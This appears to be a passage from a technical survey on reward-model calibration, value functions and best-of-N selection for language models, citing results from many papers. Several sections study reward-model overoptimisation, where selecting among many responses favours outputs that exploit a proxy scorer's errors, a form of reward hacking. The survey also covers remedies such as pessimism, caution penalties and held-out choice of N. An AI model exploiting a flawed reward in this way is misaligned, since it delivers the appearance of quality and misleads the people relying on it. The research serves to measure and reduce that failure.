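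Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets of responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses that are equally likely to be ranked in any order. A model gives the order 1-2-3 and its reverse a probability of 1/3 each, and each of the other four orders 1/12. It correctly gives each response a 50% chance of beating any other, but it gives response 2 a 1/6 chance of being the best instead of 1/3. A scalar reward model would avoid this particular error, because it can only give every pair even chances by scoring all three responses equally.

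Thies and colleagues also measured how well published reward models were calibrated when choosing the best of four responses, treating each response's share of the exponentiated scores as its probability of being the best. More accurate models were usually better calibrated, but the link was weakest for maths and for instructions with precise constraints. They suggest that on such tasks a small mistake can make a response completely wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

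### Calibrated correctness

A reward model that predicts preferences well can still give very poor probabilities of correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, on answers known to be right or wrong. Applying σ to its raw scores implied that 90% of the answers were correct, when only 47% were. The calibration error was 0.455.

Platt scaling removed most of this error with only 100 labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the same labels with two other scores. One came from their own decision model, a 26-billion-parameter language model with a head trained to give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The other came from an ordinary language model with the same base. They asked it whether the answer was correct and read its probabilities for the letters of the two options.

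| Score, after fitting on 100 labels | Calibration error | Brier score | How often a correct answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.058 | 0.184 | 80.9% |
| Ordinary language model | 0.059 | 0.222 | 70.9% |
| Scalar reward model | 0.073 | 0.217 | 70.8% |

The calibration errors were close, but the decision model had a clearly lower Brier score because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. Always predicting the average, 0.47, would give a Brier score of 0.249, so the scalar model's probabilities were only modestly better than that. The scalar model is much smaller than the other two, so its lower accuracy may not be due to the type of score. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses, the scalar model had the best Brier scores of the three, at 0.079 and 0.153, compared with 0.160 and 0.214 for the decision model.

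Platt scaling can fail when the questions differ from those used to fit it. To use the decision model as a training reward, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted its scaling constants on 1,024 answers to maths problems. These constants turned a raw probability of 0.80 into 0.71. They also reduced the calibration error in four other subjects, but the error on programming problems was still 0.142. Refitting the constants on 100 labelled programs lowered it to 0.090.

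The constants also failed on hard maths problems. When a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on problems it usually got wrong, the decision model gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The decision model still ranked answers well, scoring correct ones above wrong ones 89% of the time.

A change in the success rate is enough to cause such an error. Suppose an answer has features that are four times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones. If 36% of all answers are correct, as in the maths problems used for the fit, Bayes' rule gives it a 69% chance of being correct. If only 17% are correct, the chance is 45%, but a conversion fitted on the easier problems would still return 69%.

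### Whose success does a value estimate?

A value function trained with cross-entropy on right-or-wrong outcomes is trained to estimate a probability, because its loss is lowest when its output equals the success rate. Not all value functions are trained this way. For example, a PPO critic's target includes KL penalties, and PQM's ranking loss determines only the differences between steps' scores. Even when the target is a success rate, it is the success rate of the policy that completed the training examples.

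Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the score of a partial solution, q₁ the success rate of the policy that generated the training rollouts, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the score is 0.75, the original policy would succeed 70% of the time, and the current one 40%. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 comes from imperfect training and 0.30 from the change of policy. More training data of the same kind can reduce only the 0.05.

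Qiao and colleagues observed both parts in an 8-billion-parameter model that scored steps in problems with images. When they compared its scores with the original policy's success rates, the errors were centred on zero for familiar types of problem and larger for a type left out of training. When a 2-billion-parameter model completed the solutions instead, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

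*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured this overestimation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model. Six policies wrote solutions, and each then completed its own partial solutions many times to give an estimate of the true success rate. The table shows the calibration error before and after recalibration. "R1" marks models that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning.

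| Policy | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

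On MATH-500, the error was largest for the weakest policies. Five of the six policies had larger errors on the harder AIME problems than on MATH-500, but on AIME the two R1 models had the highest errors and the weakest policy had the lowest, possibly because a weak model's attempts at AIME problems contain obvious mistakes, while an R1 model's attempts look plausible even when they fail. The Brier score for R1 Qwen 7B on AIME was 0.414, whereas giving every partial solution a score of 0.5 would have resulted in a Brier score of at most 0.25.

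This process reward model overestimates the chance of success partly because it scores whether steps are correct, and a correct first step in a very hard problem can still leave that chance low.

For the recalibration, Park and colleagues replaced the model's head with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10% quantile, which the true rate should fall below only 10% of the time. If p is the measured success rate and r the prediction for quantile β, the loss is

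β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the predictions are conservatively low. The calibration data came from 500 MATH training problems. The errors in the table are calculated from the median prediction.

Simpler corrections that rescale every score in the same way, such as temperature scaling, worked for weak policies whose scores were nearly always too high, but generally failed on AIME. The new head could use the content of the problem and the position of the step. Its lowest error, 0.004, was for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME, where a low error is easy to achieve because the model solves only 0.4% of problems in one attempt and a score near zero is almost always right.

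*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaced quantile regression with a method based on optimal transport, which guarantees that a higher quantile never gets a lower prediction. The new method improved calibration further, but only for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

Qiao and colleagues instead trained several reward heads on one network and gave more weight to the heads that best predicted held-out outcomes. They then multiplied each head's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is the head's score, so that lower scores count for more. For example, if three equally weighted heads give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β is 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.55. On average across four benchmarks, this method reduced calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%.

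In that experiment, better-calibrated methods did not always select better responses. Two rival methods, BetaPRM and DreamPRM, each had a calibration error of 0.286, which was higher than the standard process reward model's, but their selection accuracies were slightly higher too, at 55.7% and 55.6%.

### The policy's own probabilities

A response's probability must be converted before it can be read as the probability that the response is correct. Phalod exponentiated the log-probability of each multiple-choice option and divided each result by the sum over all options. The converted value depends heavily on whether the log-probability is summed or averaged over tokens.

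For the three invented maths solutions from earlier, applying this conversion to total log-probabilities gives C, which is wrong, a probability of more than 99.9999%. Applying it to averages per token gives A, B and C probabilities of 33%, 37% and 30%. The totals are much further apart than the averages because small differences add up over many tokens. Neither result uses any data on how often such solutions are correct. Self-certainty is not a probability either, since it can exceed 1.

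Researchers have measured the calibration of policy scores less often than their ranking. In the HotpotQA experiment described at the start, the answer's probability was much worse calibrated than a trained classifier's output. Asking a language model for a verdict seems to work better. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests, the ordinary language model's probabilities had calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.21 in five subjects before any fitting. These probabilities also depended on the order of the options, and using only one order instead of averaging over both lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The model was judging other models' answers, so the results may not apply to a policy that judges its own.

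Implicit rewards from DPO are no easier to compare across prompts than Bradley-Terry scores. In theory, the implicit reward of a finished response is its reward minus the value of the prompt, R(x, y) − V(x). A correct answer with a reward of 1 therefore gets 0.1 on an easy prompt with a value of 0.9, and 0.8 on a hard prompt with a value of 0.2. The offset V(x) has a meaning, unlike the offset of a scalar reward model, but a program that used the implicit reward to measure correctness would still rate the answer to the easy prompt lower.

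### When calibration changes the result

Calibration doesn't change which response best-of-N picks if it applies the same monotone rescaling to every candidate, because higher scores stay higher. Park and colleagues make the same point about beam search, which also uses only the order of the scores. Qiao and colleagues' method could improve best-of-16 because it combines several heads with weights that differ between responses, which can change the order of the responses.

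A weighted majority vote adds up scores, so a monotone rescaling can change the winner. Suppose one response scores 3.2, and three others that share a different answer score 1.7 each. After applying the sigmoid σ, the votes are 0.96 for the single response and 2.54 for the other three. The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, so the reward model could equally have scored every response to this prompt 5 lower. The votes would then be 0.14 and 0.11, and the single response would win. Best-of-N would choose it in both cases.

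A stopping rule depends on the scale of the scores too. Instead of always generating N responses, a program can generate them one at a time and stop when the best so far is good enough. Kalayci and colleagues base their rule on Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box costs c to open and contains a random reward v. The best policy stops once it has found a reward of at least τ, where τ satisfies

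E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

At this threshold, τ, the expected gain from opening one more box equals c, the amount subtracted for opening it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.02, then (1 − τ)²/2 = 0.02, so τ is 0.8. If the best reward so far is 0.7, another box would add 0.045 on average, which is more than 0.02, so it is worth opening.

A fixed threshold would fail with raw Bradley-Terry scores, because a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each score v with κ, an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt:

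acceptance rate = min{2σ(v − κ), 1}

A response that scores 1.5 below κ has an acceptance rate of 0.36, and one that scores at or above κ has a rate of 1. An offset that applies to the whole prompt raises the score v and κ equally, so it doesn't change the acceptance rate. The program estimates κ by fitting a curve to the above-median scores of the responses generated so far.

In tests with four policies, two reward models and 200 prompts, this rule needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than a fixed N to reach the same acceptance rate, for target rates of 0.75 or more. When both used the same average number of responses, the rule found the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. The same reward model guided the rule and measured the results, so these are savings in reaching a given score, not a given level of true quality. The rule also can't detect when all of a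 policy's responses are bad, because κ describes only what that policy can do on that prompt.

A calibrated probability of success allows a program to choose the number of samples before it generates any. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99% chance of at least one correct attempt (C = 0.99), the program needs 2 attempts if each has a 0.9 probability of being correct (p = 0.9), and 44 if p = 0.1. If a process reward model estimates p as 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, the program stops after 2 attempts and has only a 19% chance of producing a correct one.

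Park and colleagues tested this formula with a limit of 64 responses. With the uncalibrated process reward model, the program generated about one response per problem, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. Under the formula, one response is enough only if p is at least 0.99. The model estimated p from the problem alone, and a model that checks for wrong steps probably gives a high score when there are no steps to check.

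After recalibration, the program used the 10% quantile as a cautious estimate of p and the original scores to choose among the responses. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B reached 83.7% accuracy with an average of 15 responses, compared with 85.4% with all 64 and 79.9% with one. The weaker Llama 3.2 1B needed an average of 41 responses to reach 46.2%, close to its 47.6% with 64. On AIME, the program used 91% to 100% of the limit, so calibration saved few responses. The formula guarantees only that a correct response is likely to be among the candidates, and the selector may still choose a wrong one.

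## What happens when a reward model chooses among more and more responses?

A larger set of responses is more likely to contain a good one, but also a bad one that the reward model scores far too highly. Best-of-N may then return the bad response.

Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score. The response with the largest error wins, and that error averages about 1.8 standard deviations. With 256 equally good responses, it averages about 2.8. The winning score rises with the number of responses even though the chosen response is no better.

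If the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much when quality and error are both normal. The real share of the lead is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and error have equal variances, the share is one half. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average response but is only 1.25 better. The highest-scoring of 256 scores 4.0 above the average and is 2.0 better. The gap between score and true quality grows with the number of responses, but true quality keeps rising. It can fall only if the errors follow a different distribution or depend on the response.

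### A curve for overoptimisation

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every response in a large experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. A proxy then chose among responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy, and the gold model scored its choice.

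To measure how strongly best-of-N selects, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and the policy's own distribution. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's responses, best-of-N multiplies its probability by Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.8 for N = 16, 4.5 for N = 256 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over a single response closely followed the curve

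gain = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon overoptimisation cancels the rise. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150 and drops to 0.66 at N = 60,000. It returns to zero when N reaches about 24 million. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

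The constants are unlikely to carry over to current systems, because these models are old and the gold model is a network of the same type as the proxies. A proxy's mistakes about human preferences may differ from its mistakes about another network's scores.

### Rare errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when it chooses among many responses, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures the model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward on the policy's ordinary responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, and all the other scores are correct and below 1. Then ε² is at most 0.001, but best-of-N returns a worthless response whenever the sample contains one. That happens 1.6% of the time with 16 responses, 23% with 256 and 63% with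 1,000.

N can't simply stay small, because the sample must also contain a good response. Huang and colleagues describe this need with a coverage number, C. If the aim is to return one particular response, C is 1 divided by the policy's probability of writing it, so a response that appears 1% of the time has C = 100. They prove that every selection method has cases in which its expected reward falls short of the target by at least

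¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, the shortfall is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For best-of-N, the worst-case shortfall grows with √(N × ε²) once N is larger than C, so the best N is about C. Developers rarely know C. When the target is a mixture of responses and C is an average over them, best-of-N can fall short of the optimum even with the best N.

Huang and colleagues propose a form of pessimism, which means distrusting high scores when little evidence supports them. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes making any response much more likely than it was under the policy. It gives zero probability to responses that score below a threshold and multiplies the probability of each other response by a factor proportional to how far its score is above the threshold. Scores have a maximum, so the factor does too, however large N is. If the factor is at most 20, the worthless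 response in the example can't appear more than about 2% of the time.

The algorithm approximates this distribution by randomly accepting or rejecting sampled responses, with probabilities based on their scores. Huang and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case reward, up to constants, and that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, but the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

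### Expected reward or win rate?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N. They point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the pessimistic algorithm in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when the goal is a high win rate instead of a high expected reward.

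The win rate is the probability that the chosen response is truly better than a fresh response from the policy, with ties counting as half. It doesn't measure how much better the response is. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have true rewards between 0.50 and 0.51, and the other 1% have a reward of 1. A selector that always returns the best response from the first group wins 99% of comparisons and gets a reward of 0.51. A selector that always returns a response with a reward of 1 nearly doubles the reward but raises the win rate only to 99.5%.

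Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's error differently, by how often it ranks two ordinary responses in the opposite order from the true reward. Like best-of-N, and unlike squared error, this measure depends only on the order of the scores.

The two results are compatible. If every answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate rank selectors identically, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal. The objectives differ for tasks such as creative writing or advice, where quality varies by degree. Win rate matches how developers usually collect preferences, but under it a slightly worse response and a dangerous one count as the same loss, so expected reward is the better objective when rare disasters matter.

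Best-of-N can still overoptimise under the win-rate objective if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N responses and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score. With N = 256 and M = 16, it returns one of the 16 highest-scoring responses. No response becomes more than about 16 times as likely as in a single draw from the language model, so the worthless response in the earlier example appears about 1.6% of the time instead of 23%. Drawing more responses no longer increases the risk, but the developer has to choose M instead of N.

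### The top of the ranking

Whether more responses help depends on the responses with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a formula that Khalaf and colleagues had derived in 2025. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses that score higher than a fraction u of the responses to the same prompt. The expected quality of best-of-N's choice is then

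V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × Nu^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

The expected quality of the chosen response is the average quality across all score ranks, weighted by how likely the chosen response is to have each rank. When the reward model chooses among N = 64 responses, about half of the weight is on the highest-scoring 1% of all possible responses.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses, and 50% of those in the bottom 90% of the ranking are correct, 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 20% of those in the top 1%. A single randomly sampled response is correct 52% of the time. Best-of-16 selects a correct response 66% of the time, but best-of-256 does so only 25% of the time.

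If Q never falls as the score rises, drawing more responses never lowers V(N). If Q rises and then falls, V(N) can do the same, but it can't have more turning points than Q. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 100, so a test with 32 responses can't rule out a fall at 1,000.

The shape of Q depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the true reward is either 1 (a good response) or 0 (a bad one), and a response scores 5. The error is 4 if the response is good and 5 if it is bad. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the high score is strong evidence that the response is good. Under a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an error of 4 is only 2.2 times as likely. With the same heavy-tailed distribution and a score of 100,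 the ratio falls to 1.04, so the score is almost uninformative.

Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, the quality of best-of-N responses keeps rising towards the highest possible level, while with Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-N eventually does no better than a random response. These results assume that the errors don't depend on quality. If scores vary most for bad responses, even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than random, because bad responses then get the most extreme scores. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell at large N although the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

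### Real failures, mostly in code

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in real reward models. They used a public collection of responses from four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 32 responses to each prompt. The collection covers five benchmarks of maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They tested 13 reward models on each benchmark, giving 65 combinations. For each combination, they subtracted the average accuracy of all 32 responses from the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses.

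This difference was negative in only six combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy clearly rose and then fell, peaking at N = 2 and dropping 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy from the start. Compared with choosing a response at random, best-of-32 lowered accuracy by 16.5 points with Starling 7B, 17.1 with InternLM2 7B and 7.6 with Nemotron 340B.

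The wrong programs that scored highest were longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include documentation. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four programs were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

An ordinary ranking test would have found most of these problems. The six reward models ranked programs correctly only 39% to 54% of the time, and low ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a smaller N almost as well as the difference in the top four did. Most of the problems came from reward models that couldn't judge programs at all, though in theory a reward model could rank most responses well and fail only among the top ones.

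In a second experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models chose among them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, chance could explain every fall in accuracy. The one clear fall was on MATH-500 when Tulu 3 8B was given only the answers, where accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The fall was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the unusual format of the answer-only input may have contributed.

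### Why results on GSM8K differ

Two other 2026 papers did find harmful selection on GSM8K. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used Llama 3.2 3B as the policy and a small reward model called OASST, from an open-source chat project. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested three policies with two reward models, OASST with 1.4 billion parameters and a newer Skywork model with 1.7 billion. The table gives the change in accuracy between a single response and best-of-256:

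| Policy | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

The problems, policies and grading were the same in both columns, so whether best-of-256 helped or hurt depended on the reward model. The two reward models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues also used OASST in their GSM8K example, so much of the evidence for a fall on this benchmark comes from one weak family of reward models. Gui and colleagues mostly tested stronger ones.

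Whether selection helps also depends on the policy. Selecting with OASST helped Gemma, but for Qwen 3.5 4B it was no better than taking a single response at any N. A strong policy makes few mistakes for a selector to correct and gives a weak selector more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

These differences don't explain everything. Yu and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Skywork model. Gui and colleagues tested the same model, but accuracy peaked at N = 12 and was only 0.7 points lower at N = 256, which could be chance. The two experiments used different policies (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B), required answer formats and largest N, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

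The results also differ less than they first appear to. With all four reward models in Gui and colleagues' GSM8K test, accuracy peaked between N = 12 and N = 24. Adding more than 200 further responses didn't improve accuracy, though it didn't clearly reduce it either.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy they call caution, which lowers the scores of responses unlike those the policy usually writes. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses. The predictor does this well for familiar text and poorly for unusual text, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The new score is

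reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a response with a reward of 2.0 and an error of 1.5 scores 0.5, and loses to one with a reward of 1.2 and an error of 0.2, which scores 1.0.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K problems and used it on three benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

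| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better. This is further evidence that OASST was unreliable on these tasks. A good reward model would probably gain less from the penalty.

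Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 responses was wrong and left out the required answer line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and moved a short, correct response in the required format from 976th to first.

Making the predictor more accurate didn't improve the selection of responses. Larger predictors roughly halved the training error, but their accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 80%, compared with about 82% for smaller ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also reproducing the hidden states of unusual responses, which makes those responses harder to detect. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states gave an accuracy of at most 74.9% at N = 512.

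### Choosing N from held-out results

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and test which values of N work. The direct way is to run best-of-N for every candidate N and grade each chosen response. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the results from only one graded response per prompt, without access to the policy's probabilities.

The method estimates the accuracy of best-of-N by taking a weighted average of the grades of individual responses. Each response's weight is the probability that best-of-N returns it divided by the probability that the policy generates it. If the reward model scores a response above a fraction u of fresh samples from the policy, its weight is about Nu^(N−1). With N = 8, a response that beats 90% of samples gets a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them gets 0.06. A separate model that predicts grades makes the estimate less noisy,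 and the weighted grades correct that model's errors.

The estimates become unreliable when N is large, because a few responses then carry nearly all the weight. On GSM8K at N = 256, 3,973 graded responses were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones. Choosing the N with the highest estimate can therefore mean choosing one whose estimate is too high by chance, which is the same selection problem again. Schweisthal and colleagues also tested a safer rule, which calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single response and picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

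With Qwen 3.5 4B and OASST, always choosing among N = 256 responses lost 1.50 points. Choosing the highest estimate lost 0.82 points on average and did harm in 73% of trials, while the safer rule lost 0.19 points and did harm in 14% of trials. The safer rule gained less accuracy when the reward model was good, as with Gemma 2 2B and Skywork, where it gained 20.6 points compared with 23.7 for N = 256.

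Gui and colleagues used a simpler rule that requires grades for all 32 responses to each prompt. They split the prompts in half. If the top four responses were less accurate than average on one half, they chose the N that worked best on that half and tested it on the other. For the six failing combinations, accuracy was 9.2 points higher than with best-of-32. A softer selector, which chooses at random but favours higher-ranked responses, gained the same amount when they tuned it on the same data.

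### Requiring answers to be common

*Best-of-Majority* proved that weighted voting can keep returning an inferior answer. Its proposed remedy groups responses by final answer, discards answers whose share of the responses is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average reward.

The threshold limits how much the reward model's errors can affect the program's choice. An answer with probability p and a scoring error of Δ contributes p × Δ² to the average squared error. If that average is ε², Δ can't exceed ε/√p. When ε² is 0.001, the score can be off by at most 0.32 for an answer that appears in 1% of responses, and by as much as 1 for an answer that appears in 0.1%.

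On MATH-500, Qwen3 4B wrote 500 solutions to each problem, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them:

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward, no threshold | 83.6% |
| Highest average reward, threshold of 0.3% | 86.0% |
| Highest average reward, threshold of 1.5% | 87.4% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |

The best threshold beat a majority vote by only one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, and it was chosen using those same problems. Most of the improvement over best-of-N came from removing answers that only a few solutions reached. Kang and colleagues saw the same weakness when they averaged self-certainty within groups of matching answers.

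On AIME 2024, the accuracy of best-of-N tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000. With the threshold, accuracy stayed fairly steady and was higher than without it from N = 200 onward. However, the threshold also discards correct answers that are too rare. With 500 solutions and a threshold of 1.5%, an answer must appear in at least eight solutions to remain. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the correct answer will usually be discarded before the reward model can choose it.

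## Do value functions and policy scores resist overoptimisation better?

Choosing by any score with errors can favour the candidates it overrates. The risk grows with the size of the errors and the number of choices that depend on the score. A value function may have smaller errors than a reward model, but a search uses it to make many more choices. There appears to be no controlled comparison of all three kinds of score as N grows. The closest experiments compare two at a time. In one, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, a value model did better than a Bradley-Terry model with a budget of 256.

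### Smaller errors, more choices

A value function can learn from the outcomes of the same policy whose responses it will judge, so its training data contains that policy's typical mistakes. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that this mattered in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human judgments about the steps in GPT-4's solutions. When this model scored solutions from a PaLM 2 model, even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, probably because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 write differently. They then trained the reward model on PaLM 2's own completions from each step, so that its scores were estimates of value.

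Best-of-N chooses once per prompt, while a search chooses at every step. If a search has a 3% chance of discarding every good path at each of 20 steps, it loses them all 46% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that the risk compounds in this way when a search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution. Keeping w partial solutions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The search then loses every good one only if at least w bad ones outscore them all. The proof treats the loss of the last good path as permanent, but a policy that corrects its own mistakes can recover from many bad steps, so it should fail on fewer problems this way.

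Search also changes the text that the value function scores. It keeps partial solutions that the value function overrates, and these may be rare in the policy's ordinary responses. Training on the outcomes of the policy's own responses does little to correct these errors, which is one reason Q♯ adds prefixes from the steered model to its training data.

### How taking a maximum inflates values

Some value functions become biased during training. Suppose a text can continue with either of two tokens, both with a true value of 0.5. The network's estimate for each token is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.55, because it is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise.

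Ordinary Q-learning uses this maximum as the target for the previous token, so that token gets a value of 0.55 instead of 0.5. If the network makes new errors of the same size there, the maximum passed back to the preceding token is 0.60 on average. This overestimation is called maximisation bias. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) traces its discovery to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

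Taking the average of the two estimates instead of the maximum would give 0.5. OVM and PPO critics avoid the bias in training because they learn from what the policy did. B-Coder avoids it by using the pretrained model to choose the next token, so the choice doesn't depend on the errors in Q. ILQL falls in between, since its expectile loss moves V from the average towards the maximum. However, even a value function trained without this bias can produce it when used in a search. If the search keeps the higher-scoring of the two tokens, the estimate it keeps is 0.05 too high on average.

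Conservative objectives counter the bias by lowering the values of tokens that the data doesn't support. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

α × [ln Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_data)]

Here a_data is the token that follows in the data and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that token has a Q-value of 0.5, and two tokens that never follow this text in the data have Q-values of 0.5 and 0.9. The penalty pushes the 0.9 down with a strength of 0.43, the other unseen token down with 0.29, and the token from the data up with 0.71, so the most overrated token falls fastest. ILQL's extra cross-entropy loss is the same penalty. The penalty also lowers the Q-value of a good continuation that happens to be missing from the data, and it leaves errors among tokens that do appear there.

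### Beam search and best-of-N under growing budgets

Snell, Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. With a budget of 256 and a width of 4, for example, their beam search kept the 64 highest-scoring partial solutions at each step and sampled four continuations of each. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by scores from the same process reward model, which estimated PaLM 2's chance of success.

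Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. A third method looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each step, which should have made its values more accurate, but it generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues attribute the losses partly to exploitation of the process reward model. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

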